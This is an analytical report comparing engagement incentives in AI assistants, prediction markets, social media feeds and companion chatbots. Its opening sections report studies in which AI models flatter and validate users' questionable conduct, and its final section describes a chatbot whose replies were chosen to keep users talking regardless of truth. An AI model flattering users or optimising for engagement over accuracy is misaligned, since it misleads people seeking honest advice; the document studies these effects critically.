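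Participants also preferred the replies that had this effect. In the October 2025 version of the study, which covers the first and third experiments, Cheng and colleagues report that people rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher for quality. Their trust in the sycophantic model's competence was 6% higher in the first experiment and 8% higher in the live chat, and their trust in its morals was 6% and 9% higher. The quality difference was around half a point on a seven-point scale, which is modest for one person, but a reward model trained on millions of comparisons can learn such a preference very reliably.

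The trust results matter more here than the quality ratings because people took agreement as a sign of competence. If they had found the flattering chatbot nicer but less reliable, a company could separate the two by asking better questions. People also rated flattering and non-flattering AI as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. This may be partly because the models rarely told people outright that they were right. When a user asked about having pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, the reply called the behavior "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that models flatter. They may still miss it in a particular reply.

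The live chat comparison was not entirely fair, because Cheng and colleagues made the non-sycophantic chatbot by telling GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." It isn't surprising that participants preferred a chatbot that took their side to one that took the other side. A chatbot that weighed up the conflict and agreed with them on some points might have been just as popular. This may be part of why Conlon and Schwardmann, who used an ordinary chatbot for comparison, found no such preference. The first two experiments partly avoid this problem because their critical replies matched what Reddit users had concluded, but those participants were judging someone else's behavior.

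The effect on judgment has a similar problem. Nobody had independently decided who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. The outcomes are also all things people said shortly after one exchange, and nobody checked whether they apologized or came back to the chatbot.

### A month of use

The second part of the work by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab was a randomized trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT over four weeks. The trial compared text with voice, and a neutral voice with a more engaging one. Participants reported their loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

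The engaging voice didn't lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text, which suggests that engaging design alone isn't enough to harm people. The amount of use was more closely linked to outcomes, and people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse ones. But the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to a particular amount, so lonelier people may simply have used it more.

Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, with moderate use, also with less emotional dependence and less problematic use. Non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially in heavy users. This suggests that attachment isn't limited to people looking for company. The study covered only English-speaking adults in the United States, and it didn't measure whether anyone got correct answers, so it doesn't show whether dependence makes people less critical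 of what they read.

### Two wishes in one question

These studies suggest that a conflict between separate groups of users matters less than a conflict within individual users who want advice. Openly social use is a small part of ChatGPT use, while advice is a very large part, and people who ask for advice often hope for a particular answer. Someone who asks whether it was wrong to skip a friend's wedding needs an honest answer but would also like to hear that it was fine. If that person gives the pleasant answer a thumbs-up, training can favor validation even if nobody uses the assistant as a companion.

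People also tend to find more uses for assistants over time. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people six months after signing up were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it could only go up. Still, it suggests that sorting users into an Ana group and a Ben group would get harder the longer they stayed.

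Kleinberg and colleagues model similar inconsistent preferences, but their user can eventually recognize that the time was wasted and stop visiting. An advice-seeker who trusts the flattering assistant more may never come to that realization.

It is unclear how much advice is exposed to this. Practical guidance includes tutoring and how-to questions, and someone following instructions to fix a tap will find out whether it still leaks. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues dealt with conflicts between people, where there may be no such test. The danger is greatest for questions that combine a personal stake with slow or missing feedback, and OpenAI's categories don't separate those from the rest. A low count of companionship messages is good evidence that few people use ChatGPT mainly for company, but much weaker evidence that validation has little influence on the reactions OpenAI could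 train on.

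## Prediction markets and cryptocurrency: from information and payments to betting

Prediction markets have already changed in much the way people fear AI assistants might. Economists promoted them as a source of accurate forecasts. Around the 2024 US election, most of the trading on the two leading platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, was about politics, but now most of it is sports betting.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In an example from Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*, a contract that costs 40 cents implies a 40% chance of the event. Anyone who disagrees with that number can expect to profit by trading, and their trades move the price. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Someone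 who thinks it is 30% sells, which pushes the price down. The price ends up as a rough average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how much they bet.

Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* lists eminent early supporters of the markets: the economists Kenneth Arrow and Thomas Schelling, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. They argued in *Science* for deregulating the markets. They hoped that traders would make money if their beliefs were accurate and lose it if they were wrong, and that everyone else could read off a good probability.

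Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also wanted the markets to guide decisions. *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting* (Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson, 2026) discusses his idea of "decision markets" for companies, governments and even individuals. For example, one market could estimate a company's share price if it replaces its chief executive, and another could estimate the price if it doesn't. If traders expect $60 with a new chief executive and $50 with the current one, the board has some evidence that a replacement would raise the share price.

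### What people trade now

The table uses late-2026 figures from DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Volume* and *Polymarket Trading Volume by Week or Category*. Both periods include the US midterm elections, so trading on politics should be unusually high.

| Share of trading volume | Kalshi, October 20 to November 18 | Polymarket (international), October 30 to November 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Sports, single bets | 16.2% | 65.0% |
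| Combos | about 69% | not listed |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 11.1% | 13.5% |
| Politics | 1.5% | 12.8% |
| Everything else | 1.8% | 8.7% |

A combo, or parlay, pays only if several outcomes all happen, and most combos are on sports. DeFi Rate leaves combos out of its ranking, so the 69% is the remainder after subtracting the other categories. Adding combos to the single bets would put sports at around 85% of Kalshi's volume. Polymarket's separate US exchange trades about three times as much as its international one but isn't in the table.

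Volume overstates the size of combos because it counts every contract as $1, even if the buyer paid a few cents. Combos account for 35% of the dollars that Kalshi's traders paid. According to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume*, 67% of the dollars paid for single bets across nine exchanges in the 30 days to November 8 went on sports, 25% on cryptocurrency and 4% on politics.

Volume also gives more weight to short bets. Kalshi runs markets on cryptocurrency prices that last 15 minutes, so a trader can bet the same money 96 times a day, while a bet on the next president may sit untouched for years. *Open interest*, the value of the contracts people still hold, corrects for this. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, put politics at about 41% of open interest on Kalshi and 54% on Polymarket, in figures from after Polymarket's return to the United States in December 2025. So people still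 have a lot of money in political bets, even though they trade them much less often.

Prediction markets have changed greatly since 2024. According to Pew, politics made up 90% of Kalshi's volume and 65% of Polymarket's in October and November of that year, before Kalshi introduced sports.

### Buterin's complaint

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrency networks, and has invested in Polymarket. In December 2025 he was still defending prediction markets as healthier than ordinary financial markets (Chepkova, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Changes Stance on Prediction Markets*). Two months later he wrote on X that they "seem to be over-converging to an unhealthy product market fit." Product-market fit means having a product that enough people want. Buterin complains that the platforms have found it in sports betting and short-term cryptocurrency bets, which he says have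 "dopamine value" but no lasting benefit to the bettor and no "societal information value."

He blames revenue more than bad intentions. Gizmodo's *Ethereum Creator Starting to Think This Whole Prediction Market Thing Might be Gambling* quotes his guess that teams give in to these bets because they bring in a lot of money while cryptocurrency prices are low and people are desperate. He calls this "an understandable motive."

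Before fees, every dollar one trader makes on a contract comes from another trader, so people with good information can profit only if someone else loses. Buterin divides traders into "smart traders" and "money losers," according to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026). He sees nothing morally wrong with taking money from people with "dumb opinions," but he argues that a platform that depends on them has an incentive to seek out more of them and to create "a public brand and community that encourages dumb opinions." This goes further than the argument about marginal users, because the business does better when its customers are wrong.

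The data on losses fit his account fairly well. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed nearly 12,000 accounts for six weeks. The median account lost less than $2, and 58% gained or lost less than $100. The most active 11%, with at least 1,000 trades each, typically lost around $140, and a third of them lost over $1,000. Overall, 56% of the accounts in Pew's data lost money, but Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026) reported a survey in which the share was much higher. Pew covered only six weeks on one exchange, while the survey relied on what people remembered or chose to report. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) reported that New York City Council investigators also found "highly disproportionate" losses among individual accounts compared with institutional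 ones.

Buterin's remedy is to find people who are happy to lose a little money because they are hedging. To *hedge* is to take a bet that pays out when something else goes badly for you, much like buying insurance. CNN describes a Manhattan bar that promised free drinks if the Knicks won the first game of the NBA Finals, then bet $5,000 on the Knicks to cover the cost. If the Knicks had lost, the bar would have lost the $5,000, but customers would have paid for their drinks.

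Buterin wants to do this for everyday spending. Each region would have a price index for each major category of goods and services, with a prediction market on each index. An AI model running on the user's own device would study their expenses and assemble a basket of contracts worth, say, 30 days of their future costs. If rent and groceries went up, the basket's value would too. The trader on the other side would still earn money for having good information, but the user would have bought protection rather than made a mistake.

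This would give the platforms a better reason to exist, but there is little sign of it so far. Weather and economics, two obvious subjects for hedging, each make up less than 0.1% of Kalshi's volume. Buterin has said that most major prediction markets pay no interest on the money people put in, which makes them "very unappealing for hedging." He also has a separate motive for the plan, since he hopes such baskets could replace cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar. And the bar's hedge was a sports bet, so whether a market is useful doesn't depend simply on whether it covers politics or sports.

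### How bad bets can pay for good forecasts

Uninformed bettors can make a prediction market more accurate, because they give informed people a reason to take part. Sports betting has therefore not necessarily ruined these markets for people who want forecasts.

Suppose a contract on whether the central bank will cut interest rates trades at 50 cents. An analyst could spend $1,000 on research and discover that the true chance is 60%. Each contract the analyst buys at 50 cents would then earn 10 cents on average. If uninformed traders are willing to sell only 2,000 contracts at that price, the analyst would make $200, which is less than the research costs, so the research isn't worth doing and the price stays wrong. If they will sell 50,000, the analyst would make $5,000, so the research is worth doing, and buying by the analyst and others like them moves the price toward 60 cents.

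In general, research pays when

*N* · (*p* − *c*) > *K*,

where *N* is the number of contracts that uninformed traders will sell, *p* is the true probability, *c* is the average price the analyst pays and *K* is the cost of the research. If there are no uninformed traders, *N* is close to zero. Careful traders would wonder why a stranger was so keen to buy from them, and would refuse to sell.

This works only if informed traders have enough money to correct the price. Otherwise, the price will reflect the crowd's mistakes. The subsidy also stays mostly in the market where people lose the money, so someone who loses a football bet rewards research on football, not on interest rates. Skilled forecasters may even stop forecasting interest rates because football pays better.

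Some of the benefits do spread across a platform's markets, because they share software, customers and professional traders. The Block reports that Jump Trading, a large trading firm, agreed to act as a *market maker* on both platforms in return for equity. A market maker stands ready to buy and sell, so that other people can trade whenever they want. Jump would have had much less reason to do this for a small site about politics.

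### Did the informative markets get worse?

Trading on many of them has grown. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) found that people traded $1.87 billion on races for Congress in the 2026 elections, up from $379 million in the 2024 ones. The 2024 figure only counts trades from July onward, which probably exaggerates the growth a little. Total election trading fell from $8.5 billion in 2024 to $2.7 billion in 2026 because 2024 had a presidential race. People have already traded over $3 billion on the 2028 presidential election.

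Trends in other subjects are mixed. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets’ Growth Driven by Non-Sports Engagement* put monthly trading in 2025 at $112 million for economics and $123 million for technology and science. The late-2026 figures for Kalshi and Polymarket's international exchange add up to about $213 million for economics but only $59 million for technology, though the categories may not match exactly. Informative subjects can lose share very quickly without shrinking, as economics seems to have done.

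Trades also move prices less than they used to. In early 2024, a modest trade could shift a price by 10 cents, according to blocmates' *The State of Prediction Markets*, an industry report. By the end of 2025, there were thousands of markets where a $10,000 trade could move the price by no more than one cent. This makes it harder for one overconfident bettor to move the probability implied by the price from 50% to 60%.

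A market with heavy trading can still be inaccurate. One measure of accuracy is *calibration*: about 70% of contracts that trade at 70 cents should pay out. Another is the Brier score, the average of (price − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Researchers could test for crowding out by comparing scores on similar political or economic questions before and after the sports boom.

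The available evidence falls short of that. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), by a longtime supporter of the markets, says theory and practice both show that the markets become more accurate with more bettors. Dune's *Prediction Markets*, a blog post from a company that sells cryptocurrency data, also reports that accuracy improved as the markets grew in 2025. In the 2024 presidential election, Kalshi's traders favored Trump when most polls suggested a toss-up. But one correct call is little evidence of calibration, since a forecaster who gives outcomes a 60% chance should be wrong about four in ten of them.

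Jacobin's *Gambling on the Wisdom of Crowds Is a Bad Bet* (2026) is more skeptical. It argues that speculation and market rules shape these probabilities, and that the platforms have not shown they can forecast. This is a fair objection to treating any price as a fact, but a weaker argument that sports betting made the political prices worse, because speculation shaped those prices in 2024 too.

Informative markets have also caused problems. Santa Clara University's *Prediction Markets News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* describes insider-trading cases over the capture of Venezuela's president and the Iran war, as well as bettors who pressed journalists to confirm or deny events. Insiders can make a price more accurate while driving honest traders away. Pressure on journalists is worse, because it can corrupt the reporting that everyone relies on to learn what happened. The bets in these cases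 were on news events, so sports betting explains little of this harm.

### Few people pay for the forecast

What the markets would have looked like without the betting also matters. Hanson has long thought that the hardest part of building a prediction market is finding a customer who will pay for the information. Once a price is public, anyone can read it for free, so nobody has much reason to fund the market. A government that wanted a forecast could in effect buy one by putting up money for informed traders to win, but few have. The earlier trials that Asterisk describes were all small, and supporters waited decades for something bigger.

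So without football bets, Kalshi might have been much smaller or might not have existed. The Asterisk essay still objects that the vast majority of bets are not on questions that could produce useful information. Betting may have improved the political and economic forecasts while giving society far less information than the billions in trading might suggest.

Betting could still hurt the informative markets by provoking legal action. Minnesota has made prediction markets a crime, and Arizona and Utah have brought criminal cases against Kalshi. If lawmakers who object to sports betting ban the whole platform, they will also end its markets on inflation and elections.

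### Speculation in cryptocurrency

Bitcoin's anonymous creator also had a practical use in mind, presenting it in 2008 as electronic cash, but many people now treat cryptocurrencies mainly as something to bet on. Based on DeFi Rate's 25% share for cryptocurrency bets, people spent nearly $6 billion in 30 days on prediction-market bets about coin prices. That total excludes speculation through buying the coins themselves. It also doesn't measure how many people use coins for payments, or show whether payments would have caught on without the speculators.

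Speculation clearly did interfere with other uses of Ethereum in one way. Ethereum's users share a network with limited capacity, and as it became popular, fees rose so much that small transactions were no longer worthwhile. Polymarket itself had to move to a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. This was congestion rather than crowding out in the sense used here, since nobody redesigned Ethereum to suit speculators, but it shows how one group's use can hurt another's when both depend on the same resource.

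### Which links hold, and how assistants differ

The first three links hold for prediction markets. Betting grew much faster than informative trading, and revenue grew with it. Sacra's *Kalshi at $3.5B/year* estimates that Kalshi's annualized revenue reached $3.5 billion in June 2026, up from $735 million in 2025, with sports making up roughly 80% of volume. Polymarket charges no fee on geopolitical contracts, so it earns nothing directly from some of its most informative markets. The products also changed to include sports, combos and 15-minute cryptocurrency bets. New York's investigators found deceptive marketing designed to create "buzz" among young users, which is close to what Buterin warned about.

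The case fails at the fourth link, because there is no good evidence that the betting made forecasts of elections or interest rates worse, and there are decent reasons to think that some improved.

This may not reassure us about AI assistants, mainly because prediction-market contracts are separate products. Even a million football bets don't change the terms of a contract on interest rates, and anyone who cares about interest rates can ignore the football bets. An assistant's users usually share one model, so training it on some people's reactions, as Meta did with hearts, changes it for everyone. Social media feeds are an intermediate case, because users see different posts but one ranking system chooses them.

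Markets also reward people for correcting mistakes. If enthusiastic bettors push a price too high, someone can make money by betting against them, which brings the price down. Nobody can make money by betting against the encouraging answer Ana gets about her café, so having more users like Ben doesn't attract anyone to correct it.

AI companies, though, have a way to earn money from truth-seeking use that Kalshi mostly lacks, provided their customers can tell when an assistant's answers are right. People already pay for subscriptions to get answers about their own problems, whereas a market price is useful to everyone and free to read.

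## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed puts news and entertainment in one list, so how the company ranks posts affects people who came for either.

The simplest feed is *reverse-chronological*, with the newest posts from the accounts a person follows at the top. Most large platforms instead predict how each user will react to each post. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of behavior, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The platform then combines its predictions into a score:

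score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Each *p* is the predicted chance that the user will do a particular thing, such as comment (or, for viewing time, the expected number of minutes). Each *w* is a weight the company chooses. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

Leaked documents reveal some of Facebook's weights. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* lists 1 point for a like and, as of January 2018, 5 points for a reshare and 15 to 30 for a written comment. The table applies the weights 1, 5 and 15 to three posts with invented probabilities.

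| Post | Like | Reshare | Comment | Score if all weights are 1 | Score with Facebook's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| A careful news report | 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| A provocative political claim | 5% | 3% | 4% | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The political claim goes from last place to first, although neither the posts nor the users have changed. A comment pointing out that the claim is false earns it as many points as a comment agreeing with it. The real system was more complicated and took into account, for example, how well the commenter knew the poster.

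### YouTube moves from views to minutes

Until March 2012, YouTube based its recommendations on views, so a video with an enticing title could do well even if viewers left after a few seconds. Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the recommendation system, compares the system to a rocket booster that speeds a product up in whatever direction it is pointing. He thought YouTube was pointing the wrong way, according to Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on why views are a bad metric*. The company then switched to watch time, on the theory that people value their time and spend more of it on things that matter to them.

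Suppose 100 people see the titles of two videos. Ten click on the misleading title and leave after 20 seconds, while four click on the honest one and stay for five minutes. The misleading video gets more views, but its total watch time is only about three minutes, compared with 20 for the honest one.

After the switch, YouTube's views and total time on the site fell at first, but the average time per video rose to 3.95 minutes, from 2.96 a year earlier, according to Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*. Growth returned, and YouTube later said that watch time had kept rising by 50% a year, according to VideoNuze. So a company can accept a short-term loss to use a better metric, and this one probably helped people looking for information, since misleading titles became less profitable.

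Watch time doesn't show whether an explanation is correct or just absorbing. A ten-minute video with the wrong answer can easily get more watch time than a two-minute video with the right one. Some creators also made their videos longer on purpose. YouTube told them that this wouldn't necessarily work, because viewers give up on a video that drags.

YouTube adjusted its system again in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction," which it measured with viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it also had two new metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time," which affected more than recommendations, according to Fortune (2019). Surveys can detect that people regret the hour they spent watching, but they are much less useful for detecting that someone enjoyed a false explanation and believed it.

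### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its ranking because engagement was falling. In late 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less, and that December the company quickly devised a new metric called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI, according to internal documents that CNN saw. Facebook launched MSI in early 2018 with the heavy weights on comments and reshares described above. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, presented it as a way to put personal connections first.

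Both motives could be real. A comment on a cousin's wedding photo is a decent sign of a personal connection, but the same metric rewarded strangers for arguing under a political post.

The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained memos in which Facebook's own data scientists wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content," including politics and news. They flagged complaints that Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, had made to the company. They also concluded that the weight on reshares made angry voices louder, and that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares." Some European political parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. If that is true, the weights affected what people wrote as well as which posts others saw.

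The memos are good evidence of what employees believed, but not of the size of the effect. Facebook defended the change and argued that partisan divisions have a much longer history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes*. Outsiders have struggled to determine the effect. One study found that posts by local US Republican parties gained an advantage after the change, even though Democratic parties posted more often. The researchers told Engadget that they couldn't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

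### What Twitter users said they wanted

A feed full of angry posts would serve its users well if they like such posts. Milli and colleagues tested this in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

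The table gives the differences between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings usually vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
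| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

People liked the ranked tweets only slightly more overall, and they liked the ranked political tweets less. Yet Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that ranking kept people on the site longer. Kleinberg and colleagues model this kind of conflict between impulse and reflection.

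Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, choosing the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and the feed also had fewer tweets from people the reader disagreed with. Choosing tweets by what people said they wanted made the feed more pleasant, but also more likely to confirm what they already believed.

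The audit covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. About half the tweets available for the third feed were ones that Twitter's ranking had already picked. Participants rated the tweets' emotion and partisanship but not their accuracy. The study is good evidence that engagement ranking doesn't match what people say they want, but it doesn't show that people ended up less well informed.

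### Turning the ranking off

The largest experiments on that question took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users who were given a chronological feed for three months with users who kept the usual ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

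People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, they saw about half as much uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their political knowledge and levels of polarization didn't change significantly.

Other experiments from the same project also found little change in attitudes:

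- Removing reshared posts from people's feeds reduced the amount of content from untrustworthy sources, but it also left people knowing *less* about the news. Most reshared posts came from trustworthy sources.
- *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a trial in which 23,377 people saw about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. None of the eight attitudes that the researchers measured changed detectably.
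- In a study published in July 2026, researchers removed posts by repeat spreaders of falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users. Exposure to such sources fell by about 70%, but people's beliefs and their ability to recognize false claims stayed the same, according to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

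These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the worry, which is that engagement ranking is the main reason people see unreliable information. People saw more unreliable information when the ranking was turned off.

However, the usual Facebook feed was not typical during the experiment, because Meta introduced 63 emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views in ordinary feeds fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency changes may therefore account for a considerable part of that gap.

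A chronological feed is also a weak alternative because, as Tech Policy Press points out, it doesn't limit people who post constantly. To measure crowding out, researchers would need to compare engagement ranking with a ranking designed to inform people. Changing a few thousand feeds for three months couldn't affect what publishers and political parties wrote, because they were still writing for everyone else's ranked feeds.

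Meta's involvement in the study by Guess and colleagues is a smaller concern. The company paid for the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but it had no right to approve the results before publication, according to Courthouse News. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence, but he also called the studies rigorous.

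Another reason for caution is that the 2020 experiment only turned ranking off, so it could have missed effects that had already become lasting. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a later experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) turned X's ranking off for people who had been using it and on for people who hadn't. Turning it off had little effect. Turning it on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. It also led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was switched off again.

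X's ranking also gave less prominence to posts from traditional news outlets. That is closer to a loss for truth-seeking use than anything the 2020 experiments found, though the study doesn't show that a focus on engagement caused it.

### Corrections that didn't last

Facebook has repeatedly shown that it can make its feed more reliable. By September 2020 it had cut the weight on reaction emojis, such as the angry face, to between 0 and 2 points. Its emergency changes after the election seem to have worked too, but Meta later withdrew them. Some employees say this was to protect growth, according to reporting that Bagchi and colleagues cite.

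In April 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and began relying on Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts. Notes reduce resharing once they appear, but they usually appear after a post has spread widely. The University of Technology Sydney reports that in March 2026 Meta's Oversight Board judged them an inadequate substitute for fact-checking.

Facebook has also dealt with problems with news by showing less of it. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents the decline. Showing less news may have made the feed calmer, but it does little to help people who used Facebook to follow events.

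Platforms may be able to improve their rankings without losing much engagement. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down for 1,256 X users over ten days. This shifted people's feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and moving hostile posts down didn't reduce how much people liked and shared posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months, and reports less polarization with no loss of engagement. Some platforms have found that using survey answers in their rankings brings more people back.

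If this holds up, companies have less excuse for ranking by engagement alone, and engagement conflicts less with other goals than critics often assume, at least where hostility is concerned. None of these trials tested a ranking that put accuracy first.

### The 2026 verdicts

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Her lawyers argued that the design of the services was addictive, and the jury awarded $6 million. A New Mexico jury had found against Meta the day before, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

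MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Techdirt accuses Meta of putting growth ahead of safety, but it warned people to think about what they were cheering for.

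The verdict makes designing for engagement riskier, since a company may now have to pay for the harm it causes. But the case was about one person's mental health, not about whether she saw accurate information. A platform could comply by adding breaks and time limits for children while ranking posts as before. A jury's decision about one plaintiff is also weaker evidence about users in general than an experiment with thousands of them.

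### How much of the chain holds

Of the cases so far, feeds give the strongest evidence for the middle two links of the four-link chain. Advertising revenue depends on people's time and attention (link 2), and the ranking formula directly weights engagement (link 3), so there is no need to guess whether a team looked at a usage chart.

Link 1 is less clear, because engagement-seeking use may never have had to outgrow truth-seeking use. People mostly came to these platforms for other things. According to Iyer, posts linking to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. This figure excludes health advice, local news and much else that people want to be correct, but it suggests truth-seeking was always a minority of use.

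The evidence on link 4 is mixed. Facebook's data scientists thought its ranking had damaged news and politics, and X's ranking demoted news outlets. But Facebook's ranked feed contained less untrustworthy material than a chronological one, and reshares left people better informed. I think feeds probably became worse for news than they would have been under a ranking designed for news, though the experiments haven't tested that comparison. They also give little support to the stronger claim that ranking made people believe false things.

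### From choosing posts to writing answers

A feed can only choose among posts that other people have written. If nobody has written a flattering assessment of Ana's café, the feed can't show one, however heavily it weights comments. Publishers and politicians adapt what they post to the weights, but they take months and may refuse. An assistant writes each answer when asked, so a reward for pleasing people can affect every sentence.

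The same control makes it easier for an AI company to fix the problem. Facebook relied on outside fact-checkers, who could check only a tiny fraction of users' posts. An AI company can add a reward for correctness and test the model before launch.

Outsiders, though, would find it harder to check the result with an assistant. Researchers could compare Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed, and could reorder X's posts without the company's help. An assistant's answer has no chronological version to compare it with. To find out how the model would have answered under a different reward, outsiders have to train another model or persuade the company to share one.

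Feeds and assistants also make money differently. Feeds relied on advertising, so platforms earned more when people stayed longer. Assistants earn money from subscriptions as well, which weakens the incentive to prolong conversations, especially since long ones cost more to run. Advertising in assistants could restore that incentive. Subscriptions still give companies a reason to please people, because a subscriber who dislikes the answers can cancel.

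For that reason, Milli and colleagues' finding about their third feed may be the most relevant to assistants. Critics of social media often recommend asking users what they want instead of watching what they click on. AI companies already do this when they collect thumbs-up ratings and ask people to choose between two answers. This approach may well keep assistants' answers free of the anger that ranking by clicks and comments brings to a feed. But the tweets that people said they wanted were also the ones that supported their side, and an assistant trained on such answers could learn to support the user's side too.

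## Companion chatbots trained to keep people talking

Companies that sell companion chatbots can say openly that they want people to keep talking. One of them, Chai Research, has published how it kept its users talking.

### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues started with GPT-J, an open language model, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then built a reward model from users' behavior, without asking for ratings.

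The team labeled millions of the chatbot's replies automatically. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least two more messages. Suppose Ben chats about his opening day, gets six replies and goes to bed. Only the first four count as engaging, even if the sixth was a nice "good night." A second kind of label counted a reply as a failure if the user had pressed the app's retry button to replace it.

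From these labels, the reward model learned to estimate

*R(r)* = the probability that the user stays engaged after reply *r*, given the conversation so far.

Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed only the one with the highest *R(r)*. This method, called *best-of-N* selection, changes which drafts users see without retraining the chatbot.

Chai then tested different reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to a group with no reward model.

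| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 of every 100 users would have stayed anyway, the last model would have kept about 13. In shorter tests with more training data, predicting whether the user would keep talking lengthened conversations by 51%. The abstract gives a maximum of 70%, which is higher than any figure in the results tables, and a few numbers in the text are still placeholders. I trust the direction of the results more than their exact size.

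Surprisingly, the model that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. People press retry when a reply disappoints them, so avoiding retries probably improved the replies. Some of the extra length, however, may have been time that users didn't value, a possibility that Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content allows for.

Choosing each reply from 16 drafts instead of four lengthened Chai's conversations by about another 14%, but it quadrupled the computing needed for each reply, so the team stayed with four.

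Link 3 of the chain, in which the metric enters the product, holds here by design because the system chooses every reply based on predicted engagement. Neither kind of label depends on whether a reply is true.
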